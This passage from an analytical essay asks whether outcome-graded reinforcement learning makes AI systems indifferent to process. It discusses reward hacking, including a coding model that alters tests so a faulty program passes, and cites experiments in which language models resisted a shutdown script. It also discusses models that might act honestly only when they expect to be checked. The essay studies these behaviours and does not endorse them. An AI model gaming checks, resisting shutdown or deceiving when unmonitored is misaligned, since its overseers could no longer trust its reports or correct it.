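The same participant imagined a play stock market in a school where the pupils don't care how much play money they end up with and only want the prices to match their favourite funny numbers. The market would then be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone replied that such pupils would quickly run out of money, and that those who traded for profit would soon set the prices. This seems right about the prices, but the pupils who went broke would still have the same preferences. A market only moves money between traders, whereas training changes the agent itself. Training therefore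 puts more pressure on a preference than a market does, provided that the preference makes the agent do worse on something the grader measures.

### What a checkable result rewards

Yudkowsky's critic singled out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a method that might make outcomes matter to a system. A developer gives a language model tasks whose results a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a software fault with a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt may include pages of reasoning and many commands. The program gives an attempt 1 if the result is correct and 0 if not. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. In one common version, the size and direction of the adjustment for attempt i depend on

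Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of all the attempts at that task),

often after some rescaling. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. In the simplest case this figure applies to every step of an attempt, so the steps that did nothing to help a success are reinforced too.

According to Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, an abstract for a conference talk, AI has advanced quickly where correctness is easy to check, as in maths and code, but much less in tasks such as research planning and strategic decisions. The argument from outcome grading therefore applies best to fairly narrow technical work. In a negotiation, the grader will often be a person or another model that reads the whole conversation and can penalise a lie.

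Even in technical work, grading the outcome doesn't always remove circles. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, multiplied by 0.99 for every step. A direct path of 10 steps earns 0.904. The same path with a three-step loop earns 0.878, so training favours the direct path. If we remove the discount and any limit on the number of steps, both paths earn 1, and the reward no longer favours the direct path. Most real training limits time or length, so Yudkowsky is probably right about circles that waste much of either.

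A concern for process works in the same way. Consider a coding model that can repair a fault or, if it gets stuck, alter the test so that the faulty program passes. Say it can repair 80% of the faults it meets. The average reward then depends on what the checker counts:

| How the checker treats an altered test | Model that only repairs | Model that alters the test when stuck |
|---|---|---|
| as a pass | 0.8 | 1.0 |
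| as a failure | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| as worse than failure, with a reward of −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Training with the first checker discourages any reluctance to alter tests, while training with the third encourages that reluctance. All three checkers could be said to grade outcomes, because the final state can include a record of who altered which file. "Graded on outcomes" is therefore as ambiguous as "outcome", and we need to know what the checker records before we can predict what training will do.

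The second checker shows the main gap in inferring that a model graded on outcomes will care only about outcomes. It gives both models the same average reward, so it creates no pressure either to alter tests or to avoid altering them. A model that already disliked altering tests, perhaps from earlier training on human writing and feedback, could keep that dislike. To train indifference to process, a developer would need situations where caring about process lowers the grade. The usual checkers do create some, since a model can raise its grade by exploiting any fault in the checker, and over millions of attempts even rare faults could matter. But this would gradually remove only the particular concerns that lower the grade in training.

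Some environments may even select for such concerns. In a related online discussion, one commenter observed that many people prefer not to lie even when lying would help them and nobody would find out. The commenter expects that when many agents deal with each other, there will be strong pressure to have such preferences and to make them visible. If sellers know that Ana won't lie, they can accept her word without checking it. Suppose they accept 95% of her offers, but only 75% of those from her cousin Ben, who lies when it helps him. A grader that looks only at who gets a piano will then favour Ana, but the reward is for being believed. A buyer who lied and was never suspected would do at least as well, so this pressure produces real honesty only to the extent that other agents can detect dishonesty.

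### Goals that fit the same training

Training also can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) studied the rewards compatible with an agent's training, assuming that all of them are equally likely.

A toy example shows what this assumption can imply about shutdown. Suppose the agent can either shut down or carry on to any one of nine other end states. Training never involved any of these ten states, so goals compatible with its training can give them any values. If every assignment of values is equally likely, each state has the same chance of being the agent's favourite, and the agent shuts down with probability 1/10. This probability is low because most of the possible goals rank some other state highest, and the calculation doesn't assume that the agent fears shutdown.

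Thorstad objects to the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely, which the toy example depends on entirely. If an agent has learned in training to stop whenever someone tells it to, one compatible goal treats a new shutdown like the earlier ones, and another treats it as a state of unknown value. Learning systems usually carry over patterns like the first, which is why they are useful on new problems, but the assumption gives that pattern no extra weight.

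The assumption also depends on how we list the states. Suppose we record which of nine farewell messages the agent leaves when it shuts down. There are now nine ways to shut down and nine ways to carry on, so the probability of shutdown rises from 1/10 to 1/2. If we also record which message it leaves when it carries on, the probability falls back to 1/10. Neither list is wrong, but the agent's behaviour can't depend on which one we use. To predict that behaviour, we would need evidence about which goals a given training method tends to produce. Still, good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that would lead an agent to resist shutdown later.

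### Evidence from stated preferences

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied how coherent language models' stated preferences are. Coherent answers are better evidence of preferences than an after-the-fact explanation, because the answers could have been inconsistent. If a model chose at random between every pair of options, on average a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

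Even if more capable models are more coherent, the kind of pressure Grace describes may not be the reason. They may just give more consistent answers to any question, including which of two cities is larger.

A forced choice between two outcomes also makes it hard to tell indifference from the lack of preference that Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on.

Studies of stated preferences may also fail to show whether a model cares about how outcomes come about. If each question compares two results and leaves out how they came about, a model that cares about honesty and one that doesn't can give identical answers. Coherent answers about outcomes therefore don't show that a model cares only about outcomes, just as Ana's consistent taste in pianos doesn't show that she would lie to get one.

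### Models that expect to be shut down

In shutdown experiments, achieving a result can conflict with following an instruction. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) told thirteen language models that a script would shut them down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had already followed up on this work in 2025, using clearer instructions.

Changing the instruction's wording can test one simple explanation of why a model might resist, which is that it values only finishing its task. Such an agent would have the same reason to disable the script however clear the instruction was, unless it expected a penalty for disobeying. If a model stops resisting when the instruction is clearer, at least two other explanations fit. The model may be trying to produce whatever result the user wants, using the instruction as evidence of what that is. Or it may obey the instruction regardless of the result.

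To separate these, an experimenter could tell a model to stop when stopping would plainly ruin something the user needs. A model that cares only about the user's results has a reason to carry on, and one that treats the instruction as binding will stop. The experimenter could then raise the stakes to see how much the model would sacrifice. (DReST training, which rewards models for varying the length of their runs, suggests that developers can instil patterns of choice that no grade for a single result would produce.)

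These tests have the same problem as Ana's case, since a model that stops may do so only because it expects someone to check. But experimenters can run a model thousands of times from the same starting point, change one detail, and vary what it has been told about monitoring. If it keeps refusing to lie when lying would benefit it just as much, however unlikely discovery seems, fear of discovery becomes a poor explanation, although a capable model may suspect that any assurance that no one is monitoring it is part of a test. A habit left over from training would produce the same refusals even if the model didn't value honesty. To rule that out, we would have to examine how the model makes its choices, and Ngo's complaint still applies there because there is no agreed account of what a preference inside such a system would look like.
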